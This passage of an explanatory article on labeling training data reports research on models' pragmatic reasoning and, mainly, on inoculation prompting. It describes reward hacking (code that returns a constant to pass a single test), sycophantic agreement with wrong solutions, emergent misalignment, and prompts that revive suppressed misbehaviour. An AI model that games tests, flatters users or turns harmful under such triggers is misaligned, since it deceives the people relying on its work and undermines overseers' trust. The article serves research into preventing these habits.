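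Bila and colleagues then let the models ask one question per structure. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. Asking guarantees a net 5 points if the model then builds correctly. Following the usual inference with Lisa earns an average of (4 × 10 − 8 × 10)/12, or about −3.3 points, and with Pia it earns the full 10. The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa about every gap and never to ask Pia. The models did this instead:

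| Model | Questions to Pia (12 gaps) | Questions to Lisa (12 gaps) | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

Each model followed nearly the same policy with both partners. In an earlier experiment with the same instructions, half of the human participants asked at least one question, even though nobody answered. Those participants asked questions on 37.1 percent of Lisa's trials and 27.5 percent of Pia's. The models also wrongly reported afterwards that Lisa left out information more often. Both partners left out the same amount, but only Pia's omissions were safe to fill in.

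All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may adapt better, but the same failure would matter in relabeling. If a few dozen runs show that the agent books Umi only because it comes first on the list, a labeler should stop treating Umi as a sign of what the customer wanted. A model could well notice the pattern and mention it when asked, but still write the instruction as "Book a table at Umi".

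### Language models as speaker models

A speaker model has to specify which wordings a person might use and how probable each one is. Language models are good at supplying the wordings. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, used them to generate the alternatives that theorists normally write by hand, and found the results well suited to pragmatic models. A missing alternative can reverse the inference, and generating alternatives this way largely removes that problem, at least for everyday requests.

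The probabilities are less trustworthy. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models gave reasonable intuitive judgments but were weaker when they had to judge alternatives on the formal measures a theory calls for. Models' guesses in the number game were also too narrow, and a language model's judgment of what sounds natural was a poor guide when Gul and colleagues used it to train simulated users.

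CLIPS successfully used a language model for probabilities, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the model a much smaller task than a labeler has. The planner had already selected the commands worth giving, so the model only had to estimate how well a sentence expressed a given command, using examples. They also chose older base models because those models' probabilities were more spread out.

An off-the-shelf assistant model can't be trusted as the speaker model in relabeling without a check against real requests. A base model is a better starting point, as is a model trained on users' messages from a similar setting. The check needs a sample of real requests whose senders have confirmed what they wanted. For each request, the developer would list several possible intents, have the model estimate how likely the wording is under each, and combine these estimates with the prior probability of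 each intent. If the confirmed intent doesn't usually rank first, or the top-ranked intent is wrong much more often than the resulting probabilities imply, the model's labels will misrepresent people, however natural they sound.

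## Training prompts rewritten to ask for bad behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers deliberately use instructions that misrepresent what people want, which would normally be a mistake. When training answers show an unwanted habit, developers add an instruction to the prompts that requests the habit, then train the model on the altered pairs. When users later send requests without that instruction, the model shows the habit less often than if it had trained on the original pairs.

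Suppose a training request asks for a Python function that adds up the digits of a number, and gives one test in which the function must return 12 for 345. The answer in the training data is a function that returns 12 for every number. It passes the test but is useless, and a model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to cheat when people ask for code. If the developer adds "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to each request, the same answer does what the request asks. The model can still learn Python from it, but is less likely to cheat unasked than if it had trained on the original requests.

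The code fulfils the new request, but hardly anyone would make that request or want the result, and the developer knows this. Nor does a model infer the instruction from each output, as it does for web pages and failed runs. People usually identify the habit first and then write one sentence for the whole dataset. (The "Generate a wrong answer" labels look similar, but a script assigned those answer by answer, to get some use out of failures.)

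Two groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried it on open models, most of them small. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with GPT-4.1.

### Why asking for a habit weakens it

Fine-tuning on a pair raises π(y | u), the probability of the output *y* given the instruction *u*, which was the executor's term in the restaurant booking. Each example pushes harder when that probability is lower. In a simplified model with only two possible answers, the push is proportional to 1 − π(y | u). Suppose that before training the model would cheat 1 percent of the time on the plain request and 80 percent of the time when told to cheat. The push toward cheating is then 0.99 with the plain request and 0.20 with the altered one. Training on the altered request therefore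 changes the model less, so less cheating spills over into requests that don't mention it.

Tan and colleagues tested this idea with an invented association. They taught a small Qwen model to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers. When the prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German even under the Bob prompt. When it was "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish under the Bob prompt. Without the first stage, training with the Alice prompt didn't stop German from spreading to other prompts. "You are Alice" doesn't mention German, so its effect must have come from the link to German that the model had already learned. A similar experiment with capital letters worked less well.

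### What the first experiments found

Wichers and colleagues trained the base model Qwen 2 7B on Python answers that all cheated like the one above. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model nevertheless solved more problems properly after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as not to write any C#, worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

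Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on math answers written in all-caps Spanish. When the training prompts included a request for Spanish, the trained model answered in all-caps English 75 percent of the time under one neutral prompt and 35 percent under another, though none of its training answers were in English. When the training prompts included a request for capitals instead, it answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96 percent of the time.

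They also tried the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of answer, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in GPT-4.1 on three datasets. The answers in one of these datasets expressed only odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

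The protection covers roughly what the prompt describes. The GPT-4.1 models still wrote insecure code, which that prompt didn't mention. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on math answers that praised the user and confirmed the user's solution, which was always right. Asking for praise in the training prompts made the model praise people less afterwards, but it still agreed with wrong solutions. Most training prompts that told it to treat the solution as correct reduced this agreement.

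Those experiments all used fixed sets of answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result from production reinforcement learning, where inoculation prompts prevented 75 to 90 percent of the emergent misalignment that comes from cheating.

### Choosing a prompt

Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that brought out a habit most strongly before training usually gave the best protection when used in training. The correlations between the two were:

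| Habit in the training answers | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| code that passes only the given test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| agreeing with the user's solution | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| abusive replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

They sketch a formula that would explain this. Score the habit from 0 to 100. Then

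habit after training = habit before training + k × (habit in the training answers − habit the prompt brings out before training)

The "before" and "after" scores are for ordinary requests, and k is the share of the change learned with the prompt that carries over to them. Suppose the model scores 5 for cheating on ordinary requests before training, the training answers score 100, and k is 1. If the added prompt already raises the model's score to 80, only 20 points of change are left to learn, and the model ends at 5 + 20 = 25 on ordinary requests. If the prompt raises the score only to 10, the model ends at 95, close to the 100 it would reach with no added prompt. In a separate test of eight traits with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

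A prompt that brings out the habit strongly gives the training answers a high π(y | u). In the restaurant booking, a high value was evidence that the person had made that request. Here there is no request to recover, and the developer wants a high value for its effect on training. But the value can be too high. If the prompt contained the entire answer, the model would presumably learn almost nothing from the pair, even about Python.

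The rule is only a rough guide. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected Gemma far better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave". None of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, but they still helped, possibly because the model learned to follow instructions during training.

Still, a prompt that can't bring out the behaviour it asks for is unlikely to work. Riché and colleagues tried three such cases: a letter cipher that the model didn't know, hate speech that it refused to write, and flattery from a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Overall, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods they compared.

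### Habits that come back

The trained model still produces the bad behaviour when given the training prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on five kinds of harmful advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt on every example. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training prompt.

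Some of that increase may be obedience, since the prompt asks for evil. But prompts that ask for nothing bad can also bring out misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" did so in a model they had inoculated while training it on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same with innocent prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, and even with prompts that meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the model trained on answers it had written itself or on answers that included reasoning.

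Such triggers are hard to predict from their wording. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state after each test prompt with its average state on the training examples. For misaligned advice, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt revived the habit, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These are only correlations, from one family of models, but they suggest that a developer who searches for prompts that look like the training prompt will miss some dangerous ones.

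Replacing the request with an invented word doesn't solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned to associate misbehaviour with a special token. Prompts that described the setting as a "quarantine" raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on tests resembling the training data and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other tests.

Inoculation can also suppress traits that developers want. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, using prompts that asked for playfulness. The model did not become more playful, but it did not become more empathetic either. Their formula predicts this, because asking for playful answers already makes them more empathetic, leaving less empathy to learn. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave on request, which creates a risk of misuse.

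### Adapters and partial inoculation

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to or remove from a model. They train one adapter on only the unwanted habit and freeze its weights. They keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the real data, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the habit, the second has less of it to learn.

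This worked in all three cases where prompts couldn't bring out the habit. The simplest version also added no surprising triggers in three tests where inoculation prompting had added several. However, it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Across all nine setups, the results were too uncertain to show how large the overall advantage is.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, keep the prompt but leave it off some examples. In their data, 95 percent of the answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5 percent are clean, showing only the wanted one. They repeat the clean answers until they fill a quarter of the training and give them varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated facts and explicit rejections of the unwanted trait. The other answers keep the inoculation prompt. The scores below show how much of the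 unwanted trait remained under an ordinary prompt, from 0 to 100:

| Unwanted trait | No inoculation | All examples inoculated | Clean examples left out | Trained only on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flattery | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| capitals | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| poetic style | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| dangerous sports advice | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| harmful financial advice | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
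| dangerous medical advice | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

The last column required 20 times as many different clean answers. Leaving the clean examples out of the inoculation also preserved more of the wanted trait in five of the six setups. For instance, when the wanted trait was stating how confident the answer is, inoculating all the examples against poetic style lowered its score from 83.4 to 67.9, but with partial inoculation the score was 81.0.

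Much of this benefit may come from the clean answers. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained only on the small clean set, repeating it about 20 times, the unwanted traits appeared even less often across a range of prompts. But the models kept somewhat less of the wanted traits, and nearly half of the answers about finance were too garbled to score.

Mistaking a flawed answer for a clean one matters more than the reverse. Pairing flawed answers with ordinary prompts made the unwanted trait much more common, but pairing clean answers with the inoculation prompt had little effect on it.

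### What this means for reconstructed instructions

When a training instruction accounts for a feature of the output, the model becomes less likely to show that feature unprompted. This is a drawback when people want the feature, as with the advice on rinsing a descaled kettle. In the Spanish experiment, for example, a model trained entirely on Spanish answers mostly went back to English when the prompt no longer asked for Spanish.

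Asking for an unwanted feature in the instruction can help keep the model from learning to produce it unasked. One web page about scratched windows ended by suggesting a glass company. If a developer pairs that page with the instruction "How do I remove scratches from windowpanes?", the model may learn to recommend businesses when nobody has asked it to. An instruction that also asked for a glass company recommendation would sound less natural, but would probably be safer to train on.

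Deleting a constraint that an answer violated has the opposite effect to inoculation. Without the word limit, nothing in the request for the bicycle notice explains why the notice is 140 words long, so the model can learn that length as its default.

Inoculation prompts repeat one request across a dataset, while reconstructed instructions differ from pair to pair. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested varying labels by training Llama 3.1 8B on political articles, each written with one of four slants and labeled with that slant. At test time they used the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. The model was even-handed 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent when trained without labels and 49.4 percent when trained with shuffled labels. Accurate labels therefore reduced the loss of even-handedness but did not prevent it,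 since the model had scored 82.0 percent before training on the slanted articles.

None of these experiments used instructions that a model had inferred from finished outputs, so the size of the effect with such instructions is unknown. A developer could measure it by training two models on the same outputs, one with instructions that mention a feature such as rinsing and one with instructions that don't, and counting how often each model includes the feature when a request doesn't mention it. If the first model includes it less often, the developer could leave wanted features out of some instructions while still mentioning the faults. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did something similar when they left the inoculation prompt off their clean examples.
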